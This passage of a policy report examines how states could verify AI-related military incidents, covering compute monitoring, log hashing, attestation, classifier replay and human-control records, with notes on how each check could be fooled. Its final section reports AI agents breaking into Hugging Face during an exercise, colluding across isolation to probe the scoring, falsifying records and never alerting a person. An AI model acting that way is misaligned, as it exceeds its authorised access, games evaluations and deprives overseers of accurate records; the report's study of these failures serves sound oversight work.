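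Selection affects inquiries even more strongly, because a government that expects to be found guilty can refuse one. WorldCourts' *International Commissions of Inquiry* lists only five commissions between 1905 and 1962, all for incidents involving ships. Governments that set one up had usually already decided that they would rather settle than fight. The statistical studies also count help with negotiations, and few of the crises in them depended on whether a weapon had malfunctioned.

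### What calmed the crises

Consent, access to the evidence and a wish to avoid war appear in many of the cases, but each had a different effect. The table lists Flight 007 twice because Russia's position changed so much between the two investigations.

| Incident | Did the accused side accept the outsiders' role? | Did outsiders get its evidence? | Did both sides seem to want to avoid war? |
|---|---|---|---|
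| Dogger Bank, 1904–05 | Yes, under naval threat | In part, mainly witnesses | Yes |
| Flight 007, 1983 | No | No, it hid the recorders | Probably |
| Flight 007, 1993 | Yes | Yes | War was no longer a risk |
| Cheonan, 2010 | No, and it had no place in the inquiry | No | Unclear |
| Missile launch, 2022 | No joint inquiry took place | No | Yes |
| Swiss channel, 2020 | Yes, for messages | Not needed | Yes, after one round of retaliation |

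Past incidents stayed calm when the governments involved wanted to avoid war, whether or not anyone established the facts. Consent from those governments and access to evidence improved the findings. ICAO could write a detailed account of the loss of flight 007 only when Russia cooperated, and neither the Cheonan inquiry nor India's court of inquiry convinced the other side.

Inferring that governments wanted peace from the fact that they didn't fight would be circular. There is separate evidence for Dogger Bank. The tsar had cabled his regrets before the ultimatum, and the British foreign secretary, Lord Lansdowne, favoured better relations with Russia. The evidence is weaker for 2020, when the clearest sign was Iran's message that its retaliation was over.

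Two further cases in Lebow's study show that what governments want can outweigh the facts. In 1937 Japanese aircraft sank the American gunboat Panay on the Yangtze. Leaders in both countries suspected that the Japanese military had done it on purpose, but neither government wanted a war then, so they agreed to treat the attack as an accident. In 1898 an explosion destroyed the American battleship Maine in Havana harbour. Many naval officers first thought it was an accident, but an American naval court, which was not a neutral party, blamed an external cause. Its finding made war easier to justify, and the United States went to war with Spain.

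Dogger Bank is the best evidence that governments that want peace may still need a third party to reach it. Britain and Russia both preferred to avoid war but came close to one, because the British could not let the Russian fleet go without an investigation and the Russians could not accept the one on offer. An outsider found terms that both governments could defend at home. A third party can do the most when two governments want to stop and neither can be seen to give way. The missile launch of 2022 killed nobody, and neither side had made a demand it could not drop, so an outsider had much less to contribute.

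Speed is the weakest part of the record. The Swiss delivered a message within hours, Cambon's proposal took effect on the sixth day, and the two inquiries that had the accused state's cooperation reported after three and five months of work. None came close to producing a preliminary finding within 36 hours, which A and B would need before their deadline. An agreement signed in peacetime would save time, but nobody has shown that a neutral team can judge a disputed shooting that quickly.

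## How verifying software and compute differs from verifying weapons

The Dogger Bank commissioners had shell marks on a Russian cruiser, and ICAO's investigators eventually had tapes. A team sent to A's patrol boat would have to judge software, and governments have little practice at judging a rival's. Most of their verification experience comes from nuclear treaties, under which they counted each other's missiles, photographed them from space and measured their radiation. Many plans for verifying AI adapt those methods, which carry over fairly well to large data centres but badly to the small model on a single weapon.

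### Missiles that inspectors could count

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not. Each country declared how many it had and where they were, and gave every missile and bomber a unique identifying number. Each could then inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year.

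At a missile base, the inspectors picked one missile and counted its warheads, which the hosts could keep covered. If the declaration listed four warheads and the inspectors counted six, they could recognize the discrepancy without an expert's help. For bombers, the two countries instead agreed to count each one as a single warhead, however many it could carry.

Weapons inspectors can sometimes detect differences that aren't visible from outside. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. That covered the Soviet SS-20, which carried three warheads, but not the SS-25, an intercontinental missile with one. The two looked the same, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* recounts, so the Soviet Union could have passed off a banned missile as a permitted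 one. Inspectors therefore used a neutron detector to identify the missile without opening it. Nuclear warheads give off neutrons that pass through a missile's casing, and three warheads produce a different pattern from one.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how compliance was verified under three kinds of treaty: those that limited arsenals, those that banned nuclear tests, and those that stopped more states from acquiring the bomb. The strongest verification system of each kind had no known major failure and detected the few known attempts at serious cheating. Undiscovered violations would be missing from this record, but the failures of weaker, earlier systems did become known. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) at first concentrated on nuclear sites that states had declared, and it repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came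 close to building a bomb while inspectors were visiting the country.

Inspectors also need the host country to let them in. The United States and Russia stopped New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, three years before the treaty expired.

### The same checks on a model

Weights are much harder to count than missiles because anyone with access can copy them. A large model with a trillion weights stored at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which a connection of ten gigabits per second can transmit in about 27 minutes. The patrol boat's classifier might have ten million weights, which would take a fraction of a second. Copying doesn't alter the original, so an inspector can't tell from the file whether other copies exist. The computer may log the copying, but A controls the computer and could alter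 the log.

Tagging has a similar weakness. Under New START, inspectors could identify each missile by its number. They can use a hash to identify a model's version, but every copy has the same hash, so they can't use it to count or locate the copies. Watching a model's destruction is also less useful than watching a missile's. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under the INF Treaty, and none of them could be used again. A could delete its classifier in front of witnesses and reinstall it from a backup the next day.

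A state has to physically modify each missile to make it carry more warheads. A's navy could send new software to fifty boats overnight, so inspectors who checked the boats one day would learn little about how they would behave the next. If a boat treats a contact as hostile when its classifier is 90% confident, A could lower that threshold to 60% by editing one number outside the weights file. The boat would fire more readily, but the hash of its weights would stay the same.

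The hardware doesn't reveal much about its purpose either. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, which distinguishes power station fuel from bomb material. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that an inspector in a data centre would find no physical trace distinguishing permitted from prohibited computation. Computing power also has far more civilian uses than fissile material, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026). Weapons can also run on cheap minicomputers like those in the Zaporizhzhia drones, and no inspectorate could track every such device.

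Measurement is the hardest part of weapons verification to replace when verifying AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that arms inspections depend on physical measurements that trained experts can confirm against objective standards, and that there is no comparable way to detect harmful AI behaviour in advance. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to translate a model's internal workings into concepts people can understand, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

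A and B could test the classifier instead. If it makes no mistakes on 10,000 test images, they can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a boat that classifies 1,000 contacts a day could still make an error every three or four days. The figure also holds only for conditions like those in the test, so images from clear days would provide little evidence of how the classifier handles a cutter in heavy rain at dusk. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the science of evaluating models as still in its early stages.

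### Chips are hard to hide in large numbers

Compute is the main exception, because training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing the circuits. With so few suppliers, an inspectorate could register chips at the factory and follow them to their owners.

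Chips already sold are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten, who cite this count, think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

Large computing clusters are also easier to detect. About 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 draw 10 megawatts, and the building that houses them needs large cooling equipment. Cooling towers are normal on a very large building, but they stand out on one with 2,000 square metres of floor space. A cluster of 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive outside. In one test, a program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed every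 smaller one. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10,000-chip figure rests on that single analysis and a determined state might hide even 100,000 chips.

Once inspectors know about a cluster, they can calculate how much work it could have done. Suppose it has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and runs for 30 days (2,592,000 seconds) at 40% of its theoretical speed:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 10²⁵ operations.

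If the operator declares a single training run of 10²⁴ operations, that run accounts for only about three of the 30 days. The inspectors can then ask what the chips were doing for the other 27. The operator can't explain those days by describing the model differently, since the chips either ran or stood idle.

Proposed limits on training runs vary widely. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, to prevent the premature development of AI that surpasses people. As Koopmanschap and Barten summarise it, the agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Other proposals set the prohibition at 10²⁵ or 10²⁷. The cluster in the example could pass the 10²⁴ limit in three days but would need eight years to reach 10²⁷.

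The 40% is the least reliable number in the calculation. If the operator claimed to run its chips at 30% but actually ran them at 50%, it could hide about 5 × 10²⁴ operations in the month, five times the lowest limit. To detect this, inspectors would need to know how fast the declared work should run on those chips.

Hidden clusters are a bigger worry when the compute limit is low. A container with 100 chips would take nearly eight years to perform 10²⁵ operations, but could perform 10²⁴ in about 290 days. As developers learn to train capable models with less compute, an agreement needs lower limits and inspectors must look for smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to become unmanageable before the other parts of verification do.

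### Six ways to check what the chips are doing

Finding a cluster and adding up its capacity doesn't reveal what it computed. Power monitoring alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulations or financial modelling, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the 2025 report that sketched an international verifier, therefore describes six largely independent approaches to verification. These are meant for rules on computing that uses thousands of chips for months.

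| Approach | How it would work | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps traces of its activity for confidential analysis | Some features are common, but a state could probably get round them |
| Network taps | A device that both sides have vetted intercepts data passing between chips and compares it with the declared work | Needs development; some versions would fit existing chips |
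| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate the total work, and secure computers rerun samples of it | Needs development and computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Could start soon; depends on how loyal the staff are to the violator |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Could start soon; depends on how well people lie |
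| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted signals and hacking | States already do this; a third party can't easily check the results |

The three approaches that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation, but the three technical ones would be open to cheating until researchers make substantial progress. According to the report, each approach should be able to verify compliance on its own once fully developed, but nobody has yet built and tested such systems at full scale.

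The verification methods that are ready to use suit a company's data centre better than a navy. Whistleblowing is riskier for a naval officer, who may face prosecution for treason for telling foreigners about a weapon, than for an engineer, who may lose a job for reporting a secret training run. Using intelligence is awkward for a neutral party because it would have to rely on one state's agencies for evidence against the other.

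Scher and Thiergart add an option almost as simple as counting warheads. Inspectors could visit data centres now, count the chips and set up cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart expect most other methods to take years to develop, although access to buildings can often make up for missing technology. A government that won't wait for better sensors could offer more access instead.

Progress in 2026 has mostly consisted of experiments and designs. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) trained a detector to recognise AI training from a chip's electric current. It was 97% accurate, but until they added a second test, it caught only 48% to 88% of one kind of disguised training it had not seen before. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead trained a detector only on permitted work and had it flag everything else.

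Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one Nvidia H200 chip and tried five ways of disguising prohibited training. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained prohibited training. When it ran continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, separate detectors on 10,000 chips would raise about 27,000 false alarms a day, so a large site would need to combine or filter them.

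The detector is easiest to defeat at the start, while inspectors record the permitted work used to set its alarm threshold. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings, the detector completely missed one form of hidden training. It also raised fewer alarms on permitted work than before, so the inspectors would have seen nothing wrong. Testing the detector with undisguised training didn't expose the fault, because it still caught that. The experiment used a small model and did not include an operator who adjusts the disguise to the detector.

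Cankaya and colleagues propose monitoring network traffic through a gateway on every data cable between a data centre and the outside world. The gateway computes hashes of everything that passes and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. The operator keeps the original data and must produce it if the inspectors challenge a hash. Optical splitters let the operator check that only hashes reach the inspectors, so the two sides need not trust the same processor.

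Inspectors wouldn't have to check every record. If the operator has misreported a share *p* of them, the chance that *k* random checks find at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*. With one false record in a thousand, 3,200 checks would find a false record about 96% of the time, however many records there are. The gateway wouldn't stop a secret computation inside the building, but it would make it hard to send out the results. Inspectors would still have to watch for hidden cables and people carrying out disks. Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device, but they expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

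Two pilots are closer to working equipment. Amodo, an engineering firm, is building a system to rerun declared work on a rack of H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment. That team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes. This account comes from the developers themselves and gives no results.

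Researchers from China and Western countries are also working on verification together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses three approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and acknowledges that they vary in maturity. The US and Chinese governments have agreed to much less. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) observes that their AI dialogue and incident channel have no means of verification or enforcement.

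They could add some later. Baker found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones, and that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of the more sensitive long-range ones. By the same logic, counting chips at a few civilian data centres might be a better start than demanding to inspect military ones.

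### What compute records leave out

None of this would cover the patrol boat's classifier. If training it took 10¹⁹ operations, one of the chips in the earlier calculation could do it in about seven hours, and the total would be a thousandth of the smallest run that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would monitor. A's navy could train the classifier in a dockside office. A limit low enough to catch it would also cover many university laboratories and small companies, which few governments would accept.

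Even a perfect record of training would answer only part of B's question. It might show that A trained the classifier on 40,000 pictures of warships and only 200 of coastguard cutters, which would make a malfunction more plausible. But A's officers could have changed the threat setting afterwards, an outsider could have replaced the weights at the quay, or an admiral could have ordered the shots by radio. None of these takes a noticeable amount of compute, so an investigator would have to examine the boat itself to look for them.

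Records from a data centre would be more useful when the AI advises people than when it steers a weapon. The reported American operation against a Chinese-flagged ship began with a chatbot's false report. If the chatbot had run in a data centre with a gateway like the one Cankaya and colleagues propose, the hashes could later have confirmed that the report came from there and that nobody had rewritten it. The hashes could not have shown whether American commanders believed the report or merely found it convenient.

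Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider putting verification devices on military systems such as drones. The devices would be secure processors attached to the AI chips, much like those others have proposed for data centres. A major limitation, in their view, is that a state could switch off the verification at any moment and break its commitment. They think the arrangement could last if both sides wanted it and each could retaliate by switching off its own devices.

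That threat works best in routine use, when each side wants to keep receiving data from the other. It is weaker on the day of an attack, because a government that has decided to sink a cutter won't care much about losing B's data. A device that stopped transmitting an hour before the shooting would look suspicious, but boats also lose contact in storms, so B would need a record of earlier interruptions to judge how unusual this one was.

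### Checking that a person was involved

Trump and Xi reportedly reached an understanding in Shenzhen that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but this gives an inspector very little to measure. A boat that waits for an officer's approval looks the same from a satellite as one that doesn't. Both can carry identical chips and model weights and use almost the same amount of compute. The only difference may be a software setting, which A could change as soon as the inspectors left.

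Records of approval would help less than they seem to. Suppose one officer supervises 20 boats, and each boat refers six contacts a minute to the officer for a decision. The officer would have to make 120 decisions a minute, which leaves half a second for each. The log would show that a person approved every one, so A could truthfully say that a human was involved, but B would be right to doubt that the officer had made a judgment.

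The two navies could make the promise easier to check by turning it into claims about physical things, similar to those inspectors checked for missiles. They might agree that each officer will supervise at most four armed boats, and that each gun will have a mechanical lock that opens only on a signal from a staffed shore station. Inspectors could count the officers and consoles on an ordinary working day and test a few of the locks. But they couldn't tell whether the officers think before pressing the button, and A could remove a lock after the visit.

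A rule like this would also limit A's excuses after a shooting. If the lock on the patrol boat had been in place and working, A could not blame the classifier alone, because someone on shore must have sent the signal or an intruder must have forged it. A government that wanted to be able to blame a malfunction would have a reason to refuse the lock, so A's response to the proposal in peacetime would give B some evidence of A's intentions.

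## What investigators can establish after an incident

Suppose A and B signed an inspection agreement in peacetime, and a neutral team reaches A's naval base 16 hours after the patrol boat fired on B's cutter. The team has another 20 hours to copy the records and send both cabinets a preliminary finding. It will probably find plenty of evidence about the shooting, less about what the software did, and least about what A's officers intended.

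### Securing the boat and the scene

A has the boat and B has the damaged cutter, so each could tamper with evidence before the inspectors arrive. The agreement should specify what both navies must do in the first hour. A would keep the boat's computer switched on, because losing power would erase any of the classifier's last results still in working memory. A would also disconnect the boat's radio, so that nobody could erase or update the software from shore, and let an officer from a neutral embassy put numbered seals on the hatches. If the cutter had sunk the boat, whichever navy reached the wreck first could remove the computer, much as the Soviet Union hid the recorders from flight 007.

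Once aboard, the inspectors can start by counting the rounds left in the magazine. If there are 38 fewer than A's loading sheet lists, the boat's log should show 38 shots. If it shows 30, either the log or the sheet is wrong.

B's radar track gives the boat's distance and course, and video from the cutter may show when the gun turned. The inspectors also need B's recordings to check whether B's crew did something that triggered the boat's actions. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko et al., 2025) gives the example of an AI system on border patrol that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. If the cutter fired a warning shot at 04:10, B's cabinet should know that before it decides anything.

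With good recordings, the team could establish that the boat fired 38 rounds from 800 metres at 04:11 and that the cutter had not fired. But it couldn't tell from outside whether a person or a program had chosen the target, and a soldier under attack can't tell either. An article in Lawfare describes a similar dispute in Libya. A UN report of March 2021 alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers, and the head of Turkey's defence industries denied that anyone had used the drone that way.

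Radio recordings help a little. A coded transmission to the boat at 04:10 would suggest an order, even if nobody outside A could read it. The absence of a transmission would not clear A, because an officer could have loaded the order before the boat left port.

### The log and the software aboard

The boat's log should list every vessel the sensors detected, the label the classifier gave it, the settings in force, the commands received and the shots fired. Before anyone reads the log, the team should copy it, calculate a hash of the copy and have both governments sign the hash, so that neither can later claim the inspectors changed the log.

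The team can use B's records to test whether the log is complete. Suppose B's coastal radar tracked 50 vessels that passed within the boat's sensor range that night. If 49 of them appear in the log, A probably hasn't deleted much. If only 30 appear, the team should ask what else is missing. This check relies on ships that both sides could see, so it can't expose a false entry about something only A could see, such as the label the classifier gave the cutter.

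The boat could make its log harder to rewrite afterwards by sending the neutral party a hash of it every ten minutes. If the last hash arrived at 04:04, the inspectors could prove that nobody had since altered the entries made before then, but they would still have to take A's word for the seven minutes before the shooting. Sending a hash after every entry would leave a much smaller gap, but the boat would have to transmit constantly, which would reveal its position.

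Next the team checks the software. In *AI Verification* (Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University), Mittelsteadt (2021) proposes that inspectors calculate a hash of a weapon's code after approving it and compare it with the hashes of later versions. They could keep the hash without learning anything about the code. He also imagines a device that periodically calculates the hash and broadcasts it to an observer. A state could defeat the check by finding a second program with the same hash, but he considers that extremely unlikely with the best hash functions.

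If the hash of the weights file aboard matches the deposited one, the team knows that the file is the one A deposited. The team can't tell from the match whether the boat was using that file at 04:11, since A could have run a different one and put the approved file back on the way home. The deposited hash also has to cover the settings, because A can make the boat fire more readily without changing the weights.

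A hash mismatch can occur without tampering. *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Kwik, 2025) explains that some AI systems keep learning after deployment, which changes their weights. A classifier that learned at sea would fail the hash check on its first day. To prevent this, its operator would have to freeze the weights before each voyage or deposit a new hash after every update.

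Attestation can help show whether the file found aboard was the one in use. An attestation is a statement, signed by a chip, about which software the computer is running. Typically, as the computer starts, it calculates a hash of each program before loading it, and the chip signs the list of hashes with a secret key that never leaves the hardware. The neutral party first sends a random number for the chip to include in its answer, so that A can't reuse an old statement. If the chip signed such a statement at 04:05 and the list includes the hash of the deposited weights, A would find it much harder to claim, or to hide, that another classifier was in use six minutes later.

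Some doubts would remain. If the list covers only what the computer loaded at the start, an intruder might later change the program in memory without altering the list. If A's own factory made the chip, A may have kept a copy of the key and could sign anything with it. The chip also can't detect whether someone has replaced the camera's pictures with false ones. And the gun may have taken its commands from a second computer that A never mentioned, so an inspector still has to trace the cables.

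### Replaying the encounter

If the boat recorded what its sensors detected, the team can feed the recording back into the classifier and see what it outputs. The team needs the same weights, software version and settings that the boat used, and preferably the same type of chip. Different chips can round numbers slightly differently, which can change whether the boat fires if it is set to fire at 90% confidence and the classifier outputs 89.9% on one chip and 90.1% on another.

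The team first runs the unaltered recording through the software and compares the result with the log. Suppose the log shows that the boat labelled the cutter hostile with 93% confidence. If the replay also gives 93%, the log, the recording and the software are consistent with each other. If it gives 20%, at least one of them is not what A says it is.

A single run doesn't show whether the error was a fluke, so the team makes 1,000 slightly different versions of the recording and runs the software on each. It adds a little noise to the radar signal, brightens or darkens the picture and shifts the cutter by a few metres. Suppose the software would have opened fire in 870 of them, or 87%. The random error in that figure is about two percentage points either way, but the result depends heavily on whether the variations resemble real conditions at sea.

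The team also needs comparison runs. If the software fires on a ferry in only four of 1,000 similar runs, and on the same cutter at midday in 20, the problem is how it identifies coastguard cutters in poor light. That supports A's account, because the boat would probably have fired on the cutter without anyone ordering it to. A's engineers can then look for the cause, perhaps too few pictures of cutters in the training data.

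A low count would be weaker evidence against A than it seems. Kwik describes a hypothetical drone that passes extensive tests and then kills civilians because the patterns on their traditional clothing confuse it when seen from one particular angle. With a trigger that narrow, the unchanged recording might reproduce the error while only 30 of the 1,000 variations did. Boats that meet thousands of vessels will eventually meet a rare combination of conditions that triggers such an error, and investigators look only at the encounter that ended badly.

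Someone may also have created a narrow trigger deliberately. Kwik notes that an enemy can design an input to deceive a classifier, and that the owner's ignorance of the weakness doesn't prove negligence, because a defender would have to know every flaw to stop an attacker who needs only one. A replay would reproduce the error whether or not the trigger was deliberate, so inspectors would have to examine the cutter itself to find out whether someone had, for example, painted a misleading pattern on it.

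A could also fake the recording. To show the inspectors a malfunction, it could search for an image that made the classifier fail and present it as what the camera saw. B's evidence limits which images A could use, because the cutter must appear at the distance and angle that B's radar measured and in the weather that B's crew filmed.

Even if the recording is genuine and the replay produces 870 engagements, investigators can't rule out that the operator foresaw the result. A's officers may have learned in an exercise that the boat fires on cutters at dusk, and then sent it to meet one. An engineer could also have created the fault by labelling pictures of B's cutters as hostile during training. In both cases the deposited hash would match and the replay would still produce 870 engagements, because the software behaved as it normally does.

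Some invented figures show how much this matters to B. Suppose that in 40 of 100 shootings the classifier failed and nobody in A expected it, in another 40 an officer ordered the shots directly, and in the other 20 an officer knew of the fault and used it. Suppose also that a replay gives a high count in 80% of the cases with a faulty classifier, whether or not anyone knew of the fault, and in 5% of those with a direct order. The cases with a high count would then be 32 unexpected failures, 16 exploited faults and two direct orders. A high count therefore raises the chance of an unexpected failure from 40% to 64% (32 of 50) and almost rules out a direct order, but B's cabinet would hold its fire only if the chance of an unexpected failure reached 75%.

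Replaying advice from a chatbot is harder than replaying a classifier's decision. In another of Kwik's hypothetical cases, officers under pressure phrase their questions urgently, which leads the language model to put speed before accuracy. An investigator who typed the same question calmly might get a correct answer and miss the fault. The team would need the exact wording, the earlier conversation and any documents the model had retrieved. It should also repeat the question many times, because such models often vary their answers.

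### What people ordered

To distinguish an unexpected failure from one that somebody exploited, investigators have to examine what people knew and did. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann 2013), a paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, contains the most detailed proposal for recording what people did. Gubrud and Altmann wanted to enforce a ban on weapons that choose and attack targets on their own. They thought inspectors had virtually no chance of proving that a weapon's software lacks an autonomous mode, so they proposed checking afterwards that a person had controlled each attack.

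In one proposed scheme, the control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls and every command. It also records codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander, perhaps from physical keys that each must guard. The state keeps this recording. A device called a "glass box", because its design is open to everyone, calculates a hash of the recording and notes the time of the command to fire. The console then sends the hash and the time to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately records the moment of firing.

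Inspectors from a treaty organisation would collect these hashes on regular visits. If they later suspected that a weapon had acted alone, they would ask the state for the recording and check it against the hash. They would also check that the command came before the shot, since a later command could not have caused it. If the console issued its command at 04:11:07 and the gun fired at 04:11:09, the command could have caused the shot. The clocks must agree closely, because an error of three seconds would make this comparison useless.

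Gubrud and Altmann argue in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (2013) that such measures, together with routine inspections and national intelligence, should deter states from cheating. They acknowledge that it is difficult to prove who gave a command. An officer can lend someone a key, and a video of an operator's hands doesn't show the operator's face.

For the patrol boat, the scheme would be better at showing that somebody ordered the shots than at showing that nobody did. Matching records from the console and the boat would be strong evidence of an order. If there were no such records, A would say that nobody gave one, but the order could have come from a console without a glass box. And if A had signed the ban that Gubrud and Altmann had in mind, saying that nobody ordered the shots would mean admitting that its boat had violated the treaty.

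Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, restates the scheme and expects states to release recordings only when they no longer affect the fighting, which could take months, longer than B can wait. A and B could instead agree that after any peacetime shooting, the owner must immediately release the recording of the few minutes around it. Altmann also suggests that states could start without a treaty if a trusted intermediary held the hashes and confirmed on request that a recording was authentic. A neutral party could hold the hashes for years and see a recording only when it had to check one after a shooting.

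Mittelsteadt proposes dividing a weapon into two zones to limit what inspectors need to examine. The parts that carry out a critical function, such as firing, form a "verification zone" that inspectors may examine. Everything else is a "quarantine zone", which the owner may keep closed and which inspectors assume contains AI. A small program called the checkpoint controls which commands may pass between the zones. For example, it could let an AI in the quarantine zone send target coordinates to the gun but block its command to fire.

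If A had built its boat this way, the inspectors could read the checkpoint's short program and see whether the classifier could fire the gun. Like the mechanical lock on the gun, a working checkpoint that blocked the classifier's command would stop A from blaming the classifier alone. Mittelsteadt concedes that current systems are closely interconnected, that forcing commands through one point could slow a weapon down, and that giving inspectors access to parts of it could help hackers.

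For the remaining evidence, the team should ask for the orders for the voyage, the history of the boat's settings and the classifier's test reports, and interview the duty officer, the commander and the engineers separately. A changed setting can alter the team's conclusions. Suppose an officer set the boat's threshold to 60% the evening before the incident, instead of the approved 90%. If the boat fires in 870 of 1,000 runs at 60% but in only 40 of 1,000 at 90%, the classifier's error was dangerous mainly because of the officer's change. He may have wanted the boat to fire, or he may have received a false warning of an attack, as the Russian fleet did before Dogger Bank.

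Test reports can change B's estimate further. Suppose that, in the 50 cases where the replay gave a high count, inspectors find an earlier report of the fault in eight of the 32 unexpected failures, because busy navies don't always read their own reports. They also find one in 12 of the 16 exploited failures and in neither of the two direct orders. If they find no report, 24 of the 30 possible cases are genuine malfunctions, or 80%, and B's cabinet would hold its fire. If they find one, only eight of 20 are genuine malfunctions, which returns B's estimate to its original 40%.

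A report of the fault would therefore damage A's case without proving an attack. Kwik reserves the term "genuine accident" for failures that happen despite all feasible precautions or that nobody could foresee despite due diligence. If a navy forgot to fix a known fault, the resulting failure doesn't meet that standard, but it isn't a deliberate attack either. The inspectors also can't recover unrecorded conversations, and a government that planned an attack would have had good reason not to write the plan down.

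### What has changed since 2013 and 2021

Gubrud and Altmann assumed that weapons would normally have an operator at a console and a working radio link. The Zaporizhzhia drones reportedly had no such link, so no console could have recorded a person approving the target. For such weapons, the last human decision is to launch. A sealed record could show what the operator set the drone to look for, but not whether anyone would have approved the target it found.

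Mittelsteadt thought inspectors might identify AI by its chips, citing a forecast by the consulting firm McKinsey that chips made only for AI would soon account for 70% of those in AI systems. He saw the check as a first pass, because ordinary processors can run AI too. It has since become less informative, because chipmakers now put AI circuits into ordinary phone and laptop processors, and the Zaporizhzhia drones carried a cheap minicomputer that anyone can buy. An inspector who finds such a chip on the patrol boat learns that the boat could run a classifier, which A doesn't deny.

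Mittelsteadt also proposed monitoring the faint electromagnetic radiation that computers give off while running. A sensor would learn a weapon's normal pattern and raise an alarm when it changed. He cited research funded by the US military in which this method detected malicious software more than 99% of the time. Like Kimpson's detector for data centres, the sensor might fail if a state corrupted the recordings it learned from. Mittelsteadt also warned about ageing circuits and interference from jamming equipment. The sensor would be much harder to use on a boat with its own radar than in a data centre.

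He also considered scrambling code so that it still runs but nobody can read it. The best scrambling methods of the time could be undone in about a day, and he judged hashes more secure. Hashing has developed the most since then, though mainly for data centres. *If you can't trust, then verify* describes a system similar to the gateway that Cankaya and colleagues proposed. The system is at an early stage, but most of the remaining work seems to be engineering.

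The gap between what states can verify about AI in data centres and in weapons may be growing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years with serious effort, but that detailed regulation of AI in mobile devices such as weapons faces severe political obstacles. Altmann agrees that political will is the main problem, and considers the equipment cheap because armed forces already record their remote attacks. He adds that researchers still need to study systematically how states might cheat.

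These proposals hardly address records that were false from the start. A hash can reveal changes made to a record after the hash was calculated, but a record that was already false will still match. In 2026, outside investigators had to deal with records that AI agents themselves had falsified.

### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking exercise in July 2026, the company let outsiders reconstruct what the agents had done. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits.

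The first visit lasted about 51 hours, slightly longer than the time B's cabinet has to decide. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts, which record each agent's actions and written reasoning, and later received about 200 more. They did not get the full collection of the agents' messages to each other until late on the last day. In their draft, they said they could not draw confident conclusions because they had little time with the larger sets and didn't know how complete the records were.

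They measured the gap on the second visit. They picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript of each message's author. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then assembled a much bigger set for the third visit. The final total of about 1,300 transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. Investigators in the patrol boat case could use the same method to check A's log for B's radar contacts.

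METR published its findings on 26 August, about six weeks after the intrusion ended. Roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the exercise's automatic scoring worked, and less to steal the answers. Many had recognised that the attack was outside their task, but METR found no agent that had tried to alert a person.

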